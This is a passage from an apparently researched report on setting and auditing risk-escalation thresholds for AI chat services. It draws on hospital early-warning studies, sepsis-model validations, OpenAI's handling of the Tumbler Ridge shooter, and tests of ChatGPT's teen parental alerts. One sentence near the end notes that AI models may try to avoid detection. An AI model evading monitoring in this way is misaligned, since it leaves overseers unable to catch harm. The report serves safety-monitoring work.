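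That improvement requires a better detector. Raising the existing detector's threshold also increases specificity, but makes it miss more true cases. The table shows estimates of how many, assuming that the scores of risky and harmless users follow two bell curves of the same width.

| Specificity | True cases caught | True cases missed | Harmless users flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
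| 95% | 1,463 | 37 | 49,925 | 3% |
| 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,046 | 454 | 999 | 51% |
| 99.99% | 684 | 816 | 100 | 87% |

Going from 99% to 99.9% avoids almost 9,000 needless escalations but misses 304 more people at risk, or one for every 30 escalations avoided. The change is worthwhile if helping one person at risk is worth four needless escalations, but not if it is worth 99.

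The probability in the cost rule applies to a user who only just reaches the threshold, whereas the positive predictive value is an average over everyone flagged, including people whose scores are far above it. In this example, a user exactly at the 99% specificity setting has about a 1% chance of being at risk, even though 12% of all flagged users are at risk. A service that has chosen a 1% threshold should therefore expect about seven of every eight flags to be wrong, and that alone is no reason to raise the threshold.

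### Comparing thresholds by net benefit

*Net benefit* puts true and false flags on the same scale. For n users and a threshold probability t,

net benefit = true flags / n − (false flags / n) × t / (1 − t).

The fraction t / (1 − t) equals c / g, so it converts false flags into an equivalent number of true cases. One true case is offset by 99 false flags at a threshold of 1%, and by four at 20%. The figures below are the net benefit multiplied by a million.

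| Policy | Net benefit if g = 99 and c = 1 | Net benefit if g = 4 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 95% specificity | 959 | −11,018 |
| 99% specificity | 1,249 | −1,146 |
| 99.9% specificity | 1,036 | 797 |
| 99.99% specificity | 683 | 659 |
| Escalate everybody | −8,586 | −248,125 |

The setting in the worked example is the best of the six policies when g = 99, but worse than having no escalation system when g = 4, even though the detector and the users are the same. A detector is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of both escalating everybody and escalating nobody. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* applies this test to screening for opioid misuse.

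People will disagree about g and c, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* calls them impossible to measure in most applications. *Decision curve analysis* partly avoids this problem by plotting net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities. If one detector is better at every threshold that reasonable people would accept, they can choose it without agreeing on g and c, but they still have to agree on a threshold before they can use it.

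### NEWS2's trigger levels

Hospital staff using NEWS2 don't have to weigh the trade-offs themselves, because a guideline sets the thresholds. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) matches each score to a response.

| NEWS2 score | Minimum monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or escalate |
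| 3 for any single sign | Every hour | The nurse informs the patient's medical team, which reviews the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team immediately and requests an urgent assessment by staff trained in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuous | A team with critical-care skills makes an emergency assessment and considers a transfer to intensive or high-dependency care |

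*Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) tested these levels at a large hospital in Birmingham, England. Staff recorded NEWS2 while the hospital's alerts still used an older score, so responses to NEWS2 did little to distort the results. The study took each patient's first score of the day, 258,678 scores in all, and counted a total of 580 deaths and unplanned moves to intensive care within the next 24 hours. It excluded patients with a do-not-resuscitate order.

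| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reviews per true case | Risk for a patient exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.0% | 79.3% | 141 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 46.2% | 94.8% | 52 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 26.4% | 98.6% | 25 | 2.8% |
| 9 | 12.9% | 99.6% | 16 | 4.4% |

The last column is calculated from the counts that Pankhurst and colleagues published for each threshold. With it, we can use the cost rule to work back from a threshold to the trade-off it implies. A patient with a score of exactly 5 had a 0.8% chance of deteriorating within a day, and one with a score of 4 had a 0.4% chance. Requesting an urgent review at 5 but not at 4 therefore makes sense if reviewing one deteriorating patient is worth between 125 and 250 unnecessary reviews. For the emergency team at 7, the equivalent range is about 35 to 53. This lower range is reasonable because a critical-care team costs more to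 call out than a ward doctor.

These ratios could be far from the ones hospitals should use, because nobody knows how much a review helps. Pankhurst and colleagues wanted to find the best threshold by weighing costs against benefits, but there was too little evidence on how many lives the responses save.

With a national threshold, staff who change hospitals don't have to learn a new one. But the same threshold can perform very differently on another ward. In *Efficacy of Early Warning Scores as the Prediction Tool*, Ehara, Masuda and colleagues (2024) found that 57% of readings in a Japanese high-dependency unit, where patients are sicker than on ordinary wards, reached the urgent threshold of 5. *Comparison and combined use of NEWS2 and GCS scores in predicting mortality* reports that, among patients with strokes and brain injuries, a score of 5 or more had a sensitivity of 97.1% for death,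 about twice what Pankhurst and colleagues found for their broader outcome. An AI company that copies a threshold from another service could get equally different results.

Ehara and colleagues chose their own cut-offs from the curve of sensitivity against false alarms and arrived at a NEWS of between 6 and 8, depending on the outcome. A cut-off chosen this way still implies how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, even though nobody has stated it. One common method picks the point where sensitivity plus specificity is highest, which gives missing 1% of true cases the same weight as flagging 1% of harmless ones. In the worked example, missing one suicidal user would then count the same as flagging 666 harmless users.

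### Thresholds set by sensitivity or staffing

Some developers set the threshold to catch a chosen share of true cases (the sensitivity). This suits serious dangers when the response takes few resources, but it puts no limit on false alarms. For the hospital system whose threshold had been 0.72, a sensitivity of 90% would mean about 12 alerts for every correct one. In Birmingham, each additional 10 percentage points of sensitivity doubled the number of alerts. In the worked example, increasing sensitivity from 90% to 97.5% finds 113 more people at risk but adds almost 40,000 false alarms.

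Others start from how many alerts their staff can handle. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (2016) describes two Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California that agreed, before their system went live, to send an alert when a patient's estimated risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reached 8%. At that threshold the system caught only 25% of cases, with a specificity of 98%. Staff evaluated 10 to 12 patients for each true case, a workload clinicians considered acceptable.

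Those figures also allow a rough check of calibration. If every flagged patient really had a risk of at least 8%, at least 8% of the alerts should be right. One in 10 to 12 is between 8% and 10%, so the system narrowly passes.

The Kaiser hospitals could tolerate a score that missed 75% of cases because nurses, doctors and families could still call the rapid response team themselves. A chatbot user whom the detector misses usually has no such backup, so a sensitivity that low is harder to justify in a chat service.

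*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that staff agree on an "alert budget" before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive care unit scores every patient six times a day, or 120 scores in total. If the system flags 5% of them, staff get six alerts a day. If they will tolerate only two, the system can flag no more than 1.7%.

An alert budget prevents a system from producing more alerts than staff can answer, and it is easy to explain to them. Its weakness is that it depends on staffing instead of risk. If a hospital cut its response team in half, the threshold would go up, though the patients would be no safer. For a service that escalates to human reviewers, it would be better to calculate the threshold from costs first and then check whether the reviewers can handle the resulting alerts. If they can't, the cases between that threshold and the one they can handle are worthwhile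 escalations that the service gives up by not hiring more reviewers.

### Does a lower hospital threshold save lives?

Some doctors think waiting for a NEWS of 7 is dangerous. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative at a federal hospital in North Chicago. Any one of 14 warning signs, including a general "condition of concern", is enough to call for help. An intensive-care nurse and a resident doctor then reach the patient within 10 minutes.

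Gazmuri and colleagues examined 182 calls made between July 2022 and August 2023 and estimated what each patient's NEWS would have been. Only 10 patients (5.5%) reached 7, while 158 (86.8%) scored 4 or less. Yet 122 of the 182 moved to a higher level of care, including 58 who went to intensive care. The hospital had three cardiac arrests in 3,554 admissions, or 0.8 per 1,000. They conclude that their system outperformed NEWS, "markedly reducing in-hospital cardiac arrests".

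The study had no comparison group and no data from before the system was introduced, so it can't show that cardiac arrests fell. It compares the hospital's rate with published rates of 1.4 to 11.8 per 1,000 at 101 veterans' hospitals, whose patients may have been sicker. With only three arrests, the hospital's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5 per 1,000, which overlaps with the published range.

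The NEWS estimates are also too low because Gazmuri and colleagues scored only the sign that prompted each call. They gave that sign the maximum points, which they considered generous to NEWS, but left out every other abnormal reading. Suppose the breathing rate of the invented surgical patient with a NEWS2 of 6 rises to 30, and a nurse calls the team about it. Her full score would now be 7, enough for an emergency response. Under the study's method, she would score 3 and count as a low-risk patient whom NEWS had missed.

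The transfers are weak evidence too. The same hospital staff who answered the calls decided whom to transfer, and 57 of the 122 patients went to the emergency department for evaluation, mostly from the hospital's nursing home. The study also includes only patients for whom somebody called, so it leaves out any patient who had a high NEWS but for whom none of the 14 signs led to a call.

Part of the disagreement comes from how American veterans' hospitals use NEWS. In their version, they advise staff against intervening solely because one sign scores 3, whereas the Royal College recommends a medical review in its chart. A British hospital that follows the chart already has some of the protection that Gazmuri and colleagues want.

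They may still be right that 7 is too high to be the only trigger. The Birmingham data are much better evidence, since a threshold of 7 on the first score of the day caught only 26% of patients who deteriorated. But a lower threshold would require more staff. Pankhurst and colleagues estimated that lowering it from 7 to 5 would increase the share of patients who trigger an alert on a given day from 4.1% to 12.3%. At an hour per response, and one response per patient per day, the hospital would need 2.6 full-time clinicians for every 100 patients instead of 0.9.

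The Chicago team answered only about three calls a week despite the low threshold, probably because nurses used their judgement about when to call. The team might be much busier if software called it automatically for each of the 14 signs.

### Different thresholds for different responses

The cost rule gives each response its own threshold, because a false escalation is much worse when it leads to a police visit than when it leads to a switch to another model. The ratios in this table are invented.

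| Response | Benefit to a true case : cost of a false escalation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a stronger model | 99 : 1 | 1% |
| Have a reviewer read the chat | 19 : 1 | 5% |
| Notify a relative or friend | 4 : 1 | 20% |
| Call the police | 1 : 1 | 50% |

An unnecessary switch to a stronger model does little harm, and the service can reverse it at the next message, but it cannot take back a message telling a user's mother that the user may be suicidal.

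The early steps also collect information for the later ones. In the worked example, 12% of flagged users are at risk, which isn't enough for the third step. Suppose reviewers read all 11,335 flagged conversations and confirm 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones. They would pass on 1,215 true cases and 499 false ones, so 71% of the users they passed on would be at risk. Review would need dozens of staff and would miss 135 true cases, but the service could notify relatives without a near-perfect detector.

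According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), staff who read a conversation flagged for possible violence can use structured criteria to pass it on for deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. Defining the threshold in words leaves room for judgement but makes it hard for outsiders to tell how strict it is.

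A shooting in Canada showed how much can depend on the threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a user who had described scenarios of gun violence. The Decoder reported that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided the activity didn't meet the threshold, and OpenAI only banned the account. The following February, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*).

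The detector and the threshold for human review had both worked in this case, but the user stayed below the threshold for calling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will report them, and the company would now report the same account.

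It is hard to tell from one terrible case whether the old threshold was wrong. Everyone knows about the missed attack, but not about the people police would have visited needlessly under a lower threshold. O'Leary gave no estimate of how many more users the new criteria would affect.

The cost rule, applied mechanically, could justify reporting almost anyone. If preventing a shooting is worth 999 mistaken police visits, the threshold is 0.1%, and 999 of every 1,000 users who just reach it would be harmless. But this calculation probably overstates the benefit, because a report only helps if the police can act on it, and they may not be able to do much about a vague worry over a user who hasn't broken any law.

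The calculation also understates the harm of a mistaken police visit. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), which supports a law requiring companies to report serious threats, acknowledges that the arrival of police can startle people and lead to serious harm. Each report may also discourage other users from confiding in the chatbot, an effect that reviewers miss when they consider one conversation at a time. These are good reasons to set the threshold for contacting police well above the one for switching models, though they don't determine how far above.

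### When to reset a threshold

A fixed threshold can become wrong as the models change. If the default model improves, escalation helps less, so the threshold should rise. In the earlier example, halving the default model's failure rate from 20% to 10% reduced the escalation gain from 12 points to 2. That would cut g from 99 to 16.5 and raise the threshold from 1% to about 5.7%. If the escalation target improves instead, the threshold should fall.

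A change in the users affects calibration instead. If the share of users at risk doubled but their messages looked the same as before, a conversation scored at 1% would have an actual risk of almost 2%. The service would then miss conversations it was meant to escalate. A service that always flags the highest-scoring 1% of conversations would have a worse problem, because it would escalate the same share during a crisis as in a quiet week.

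*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a hospital in Wigan, England, that gives an amber alert at a score of 50 and a red alert at 80. The paper suggests increasing monitoring after an amber alert and calling for emergency help after a red one. In the first three months of live testing, 60% of red alerts were right, compared with 16% of alerts based on a NEWS2 score of 7 or more. However, red alerts caught only 14% of deteriorations, while the NEWS2 threshold caught 38%.

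When Joshi and colleagues extended the test to 11 months, the red alert's precision fell from 60% to 39%. They describe performance as consistent because the system still did much better than NEWS2, whose precision had also fallen, to 11%. But the drop is large for staff who have learned to treat a red alert as probably real. The share of patients who deteriorated fell from 3.3% to 2.8%, but that alone would lower precision only to about 56%. Some of the remaining drop may be due to chance, because there were only 86 deteriorations in the first three months. The 11 months appear to include those three, so precision in the later months was probably below 39%.

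It would make sense to recheck the threshold after every change to the detector or either model, and on a regular schedule in between. O'Leary committed OpenAI to periodically assessing the thresholds that its automated systems use to detect possible violence. The cancer clinics described in *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* revisited theirs many times after launch. Their dashboards showed a high rate of pain alerts on the day after surgery, when pain is expected, so they turned off alerts for certain questions during the first few days.

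A service can test a new threshold before anyone depends on it. For two weeks before the Kaiser system went live, programmers phoned its alerts to a few senior doctors instead of showing them in patients' records. The doctors could see what kind of patient was reaching the 8% threshold. A chat service could similarly record which conversations a new threshold would escalate, then have clinicians read a sample of the conversations that only the old or only the new threshold would escalate before switching.

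## Finding the cases the system misses

An operator can count false escalations by reading the flagged conversations, but missed cases are much harder to count. In the worked example, the detector misses 150 people at risk, who are scattered among 988,665 unflagged users whose conversations nobody has a reason to read.

A system can miss a case at several stages. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*, a review of hospital research, distinguishes between never calling the rapid response team for a patient and calling it late. In an AI service, the detector may never flag a user, flag them too late, or flag them in time but get no proper response. A better detector can fix a missing or late flag, but it makes no difference when reviewers decide not to help a flagged user.

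### Never flagged

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic, before anyone outside the company had adequately checked how many cases it missed. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and quick treatment saves lives. The model gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the results were as follows:

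| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught 18% of cases, so the model's 33% was less than twice the rate expected by chance. The area under the curve was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported.

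The sepsis alert system was less useful than the 843 cases it caught suggest, because doctors had already noticed many of them. Only 183 of the patients it flagged had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to handle about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert could have sped up.

Part of the disagreement with Epic is about what counts as a case. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who accepted Epic's analysis but considered its definition of sepsis too imprecise because it relied on billing codes alone. Chat services have the same problem. A company that counts only explicit statements of suicidal intent as true cases will find few misses, because those are the cases its detector catches best.

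Epic has since replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and found areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a big improvement, but the study leaves out two groups of missed patients.

Some patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before they had a blood-count result. The model can't score these patients reliably, so the study excluded them. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

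The study's definition of sepsis also required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore doesn't count as a case, although an alert might have helped that patient most. A chat service would make the same mistake if it measured sensitivity only on conversations that a reviewer or a user's relative had already reported.

The clearest public test of missed cases in a chatbot covers the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) draws on more than 4,000 prompts, sent before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT on 18 August. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group that gets some of its funding from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

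Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that no parent received an alert across more than a dozen new accounts used by the institute's testers. On one account, linked to a parent's, a tester posing as a 13-year-old told ChatGPT that she had cut herself before and wanted to go deeper, and she kept talking about harming herself for 15 minutes. On another, a tester wrote during a 30-minute conversation about needing to "make a plan to end it and then stick with it". Other conversations, about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder, lasted up to an hour.

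OpenAI disputes what this shows. It told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that much of the testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Fowler replies that OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests, and that testers also saw failures long after that window, though he doesn't say how many.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the alerts had been active and worked half the time, the chance of getting none on 13 accounts would have been about 1 in 8,000. But the tests can't show which part of the system failed. The detector may have missed the conversations, OpenAI's reviewers may have read them and decided against an alert, or the link may have been inactive.

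The institute did receive four alerts elsewhere in its testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. It infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. That is possible, especially since OpenAI's safety summaries give its systems more information when a user has earlier chats. However, the older accounts had also had plenty of time to finish linking, so the four alerts fit OpenAI's explanation just as well. Someone could settle this by linking new accounts, waiting two days and then holding the same conversations. Under either explanation, a parent who sets up alerts out of immediate concern may have no protection that night.

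A teenager who signs up as an adult may not get the teen protections. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from adult accounts, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework and eventually stating that they were 13. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals of age, that it can take up to two weeks to decide, and that the user gets some weaker protections in the meantime.

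The institute's reviewers also found that ChatGPT left out more than one in four of the crisis referrals they thought a teenager needed. OpenAI responded that its own, larger data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s. Both could be true, because the extra information may have gone to teenagers who didn't need it. Researchers can learn little about missed cases by counting how often hotline information appears unless they also check who should have received it.

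OpenAI had acknowledged some of these weaknesses in August 2025. It wrote that content it should have blocked sometimes got through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. It also found that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. A missed flag is therefore more dangerous late in a long conversation, when the default model's own safeguards may be less reliable.

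OpenAI planned to fix the classifier by adjusting its thresholds. That works for conversations that score slightly too low, but some risks barely raise the score. OpenAI gave the example of a user who has gone two nights without sleep and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have taken this as play. If a detector built around self-harm scores such a message near zero, no sensible threshold will catch it.

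### Flagged too late

Late flags are easy to overlook because many statistics count them as successes. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as caught if any score reached the threshold before sepsis began. At Emory Healthcare, half of those correct warnings came less than two hours before onset. Sword Health's detector also flagged about a fifth of risky conversations late.

*Delayed emergency team calls and associated hospital mortality* (Chen, Bellomo and colleagues, 2015) examined 3,135 emergency calls at 23 hospitals. Almost a third were delayed, meaning they came more than 15 minutes after staff had documented that the patient was unstable. The odds of death were 1.79 times as high after a delayed call (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.27). At that ratio, if 10% of patients died after a prompt call, about 17% would die after a delayed one.

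Delays were nearly as common at other hospitals. *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) found that staff at a Portuguese hospital had failed to call the team properly in 22% of 285 cases. A Brazilian study summarised in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* found delays for 21% of 1,148 patients, and they were more common when a doctor made the call (29%) than when a nurse did (18%). All of these rates cover only patients for whom someone eventually called, so the true share of patients who didn't get timely help must be higher.

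The link with mortality is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues found that delays were more likely at night and for patients who were over 75, had low blood pressure or were losing consciousness. Many of these patients would have had a worse chance of survival even with a prompt call. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the hospital recorded, such as age.

Churpek, Wendlandt and colleagues (2016), in *Association Between Intensive Care Unit Transfer Delay and Hospital Mortality*, tried to reduce the problem by measuring delay from the same level of illness for every patient. They retrospectively calculated eCART scores for patients at five hospitals and measured the time from the first score of 60 or more to transfer to intensive care. Of the 3,789 patients who reached that score before a transfer, 46% waited more than six hours. Of the patients who waited that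 long, 33.2% died, compared with 24.5% of those who moved sooner. Each additional hour was associated with a 3% increase in the odds of death, and this barely changed when the researchers adjusted for vital signs and laboratory results.

Churpek and colleagues had no record of treatment, so some of the patients who waited may have received the right care on the ward but not responded to it. The study also includes only patients who went to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest. This leaves out many of the people for whom waiting turned out well, because they reached a score of 60, stayed on the ward and recovered.

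There is also a bias in the other direction, because the patients who were moved quickly had been deteriorating faster. Churpek and colleagues think the benefit of earlier treatment most likely explains their results. They are probably right that delay does some harm, but the figure of 3% an hour is more likely to be too high than too low.

A chat service can at least measure its delays. Reviewers can take a sample of true cases and mark the first message in each that should have raised concern. The service can then count the turns until the flag and the minutes until somebody responded. Counting only flags raised within, say, one turn of the marked message would give a lower but more realistic sensitivity.

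### Flagged but not acted on

Staff sometimes recognise an emergency and still don't call for help. In *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, Shearer and colleagues checked the charts of 570 patients at four Australian hospitals and found 23 who were unstable. Ten of the 23 didn't get the call they should have. Of the staff interviewed about missed calls, 69% had recognised that the patient met the criteria for a call, and 76% had been quite or very concerned. Their most common reason for not calling was that they felt the ward had things under control. Ten patients is a tiny sample, but the interviews suggest that a more accurate score wouldn't have helped most of them.

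The best-documented AI case is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI banned the shooter's account in June 2025. The attack eight months later killed eight people and, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), injured about 25. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). The company said it had not alerted police earlier because it had not identified credible or imminent planning, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026).

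BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the shooter opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. Banning a dangerous user can make later detection harder, because a new account lacks the history that made the old one stand out.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa that month. Geist writes that Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, was disappointed that the executives hadn't brought substantial new safety protocols, and that the justice minister threatened regulation if the company didn't change. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary described the more flexible referral criteria in a letter to Solomon. She added that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases.

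It isn't clear when OpenAI changed the criteria. Global News asked for the exact date, after getting no answer to similar questions the day before the letter. The date matters because a company that relaxes its criteria can review accounts it has already banned. If OpenAI relaxed its criteria before the shooting, reviewing the June 2025 decision might have led to a referral. Any service that lowers its threshold for action should recheck its old cases, since somebody has already found and read them.

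The parties also dispute who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that staff recommended alerting the police and that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia filed its own suit in California in September 2026, and that its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history.

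Without the chats, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers misread the danger, applied criteria that were too strict, or made the right recommendation but were overruled. Better training would help if reviewers misread the danger, but not if managers overruled them. It is also unknown whether the police could have prevented the shooting.

A service can look for this kind of miss by having a second reviewer read a sample of the cases in which the first reviewer took no action, without seeing the first decision. This takes little extra work. In the earlier example, reviewers read all 11,335 flagged conversations and dismissed 9,621 of them, including 135 true cases. A random sample of 1,000 dismissals would contain about 14 of the 135.

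### Estimating the misses nobody has read

Searching unflagged conversations finds far fewer cases for the same effort. In the worked example, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain about 1.5 missed cases on average, with a 22% chance of containing none. Reading one ten-minute conversation from each user would take 42 full-time staff a week. If they found two cases, the best estimate would be 198 misses in total, but any number from about 24 to 714 would be plausible. The audit of Ash could use a random sample of only 600 conversations because about 1% of them involved real risk, roughly 66 times the rate in the worked example.

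A more efficient method is to take a larger share of the sample from just below the threshold, where missed cases are more common, and then correct for the oversampling. The table uses the same two bell curves as the table of specificities in the previous section. It divides the unflagged users into three bands by score and splits the same 10,000 conversations among them.

| Score | Unflagged users | Missed cases | Conversations read | Cases expected in the sample | Each case found counts as |
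|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 40,053 | 113 | 4,000 | 11.3 | 10 |
| Lower | 149,808 | 33 | 3,000 | 0.7 | 50 |
| Lowest | 798,804 | 4 | 3,000 | 0.02 | 266 |

The last column is the weight, which is the number of users in the band divided by the number of conversations read. The estimate for the whole service is

missed cases = sum over the bands of (cases found × users in band / conversations read in band).

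If reviewers find 11 missed cases in the top band, one in the middle and none in the bottom, the estimated total of missed cases is 11 × 10 + 1 × 50 + 0 = 160. The system caught 1,350 cases, so its estimated sensitivity is 1,350 / (1,350 + 160), or 89%, close to the true 90%.

This sample would contain about 12 missed cases instead of 1.5, and the standard error of the estimate would fall from about 122 to 62. A random sample would have to be almost four times as large to reach the same standard error.

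Reviewers can sample too heavily from the top band. Reading 8,000 conversations there and 1,000 in each of the other bands would turn up about 23 cases, which is useful for retraining the detector. But the standard error would rise to 94, because a single case found in the bottom band would add 799 to the estimate.

The bell curves are also least reliable in the bottom band. Under these curves, only four people at risk score that low, but a real detector may give very low scores to anyone who writes in slang, in a language it handles badly or in a private code. People, and in some settings AI models, may also try to avoid detection. Finding no cases in 3,000 conversations rules out only a rate above about 0.1%, so the system could still be missing 800 people in that band. If the service repeats the check for ten weeks and still finds none, the limit falls to about 80 a week.

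Reviewers' mistakes matter more here than anywhere else. If they wrongly judged one in every 1,000 harmless conversations to be risky, they would report three false cases in the bottom band, which the weights would turn into 800 nonexistent misses. Every case found in a low band therefore needs a second and perhaps a third reader. The review also intrudes on privacy, because nearly all of the 10,000 people whose conversations are read have given the service no reason to look.

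### Planted conversations, second detectors and incident reports

Planted test conversations avoid the problem of rarity, because the tester knows that every one of them should be flagged. They can also test the entire system, from the detector to the message on a parent's phone, as Common Sense Media's tests did. A company testing its own system this way could see at which stage each test stopped, which the outside testers couldn't. It would need to intercept any alerts before they reached the police or a real relative.

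Planted conversations contain only the risks their writers thought of. A tester checking whether alerts work will probably write something fairly explicit, while a real teenager might spend an hour hinting. Developers may also tune the detector until it passes, so a service needs to keep some conversations secret from them and write new ones regularly.

A second detector can search real users' conversations for cases the original detector missed. Suppose a language-model judge reads everyone's conversations for a week, and people confirm that 1,200 of the users it flags are true cases. If the original detector caught 1,080 of those, its estimated sensitivity is 1,080 / 1,200, or 90%. The judge doesn't need to catch every true case to produce this estimate.

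But the two detectors have to make their mistakes independently, and they usually won't, because both read the same text and detect explicit statements more easily than hints. If they overlapped on 1,150 of the 1,200 cases, the estimated sensitivity would be 96%, which implies 59 missed cases when there are really 150. A detector that uses different information would help more. In a hospital, a nurse can notice that a patient looks ill before the vital signs change, but a chat service rarely has anything comparable.

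Incident reports come from outside the system, so they can reveal misses that no detector or tester anticipated. A cardiac arrest on a hospital ward is hard to overlook, but a chat service may never learn that a user has died. It hears mostly about cases in which a family found the chats, a journalist investigated or somebody sued. These reports are far too selective for estimating a miss rate, and they can arrive months after the conversation.

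Each death or attack that a service learns of is worth investigating individually. The service can look up the highest score that the person's conversations received. A score just under the threshold is a reason to reconsider the threshold, while a score near zero means the detector needs examples of that kind of conversation. If the score was above the threshold, the service should find out who saw the flag and what they did next.

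## Limiting false alarms and alarm fatigue

Most ways of finding missed cases also produce more false alarms. A service that lowers its threshold or adds a second detector will flag more people at risk, but it will also send reviewers more harmless conversations. If reviewers start to skim, the service can end up helping fewer people than before.

### Why people ignore alarms

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly or weakly to alarms after getting many, most of which were false or needed no action. Ignoring an alarm is often reasonable at the time. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) found that only 1% of alarms about patients' condition on a children's ward needed any action. If each check took two minutes, a nurse who checked every alarm would spend 200 minutes for each one that mattered, time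 she also needs for other patients. When she ignores an alarm, there is a 99% chance that nothing bad happens, so she learns that ignoring them is safe, even though the alarm that matters may sound the same as the rest.

In an AI service, the number of people who get help from reviewers is

people helped = true cases × sensitivity × share of true flags that reviewers handle properly.

In the worked example, raising the threshold to a specificity of 99.9% cuts false flags from 9,985 to 999 but also cuts true flags from 1,350 to 1,046. The lower threshold helps more people if reviewers never make mistakes. But the higher one does if reviewers handle every true case properly at that threshold and fewer than 77% at the lower one. A service needs to know how carefully its reviewers work at a given volume of flags before it sets the threshold.

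### How many alarms are false

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every bedside monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, over 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

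Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms, because the monitor had trouble detecting weak heartbeat signals. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

Many of the true alarms also needed no treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

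Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how staff responded to them. Their study shows that the conditions for alarm fatigue exist, but not whether nurses respond to alarms more slowly as a result.

### Whether more alarms slow the response

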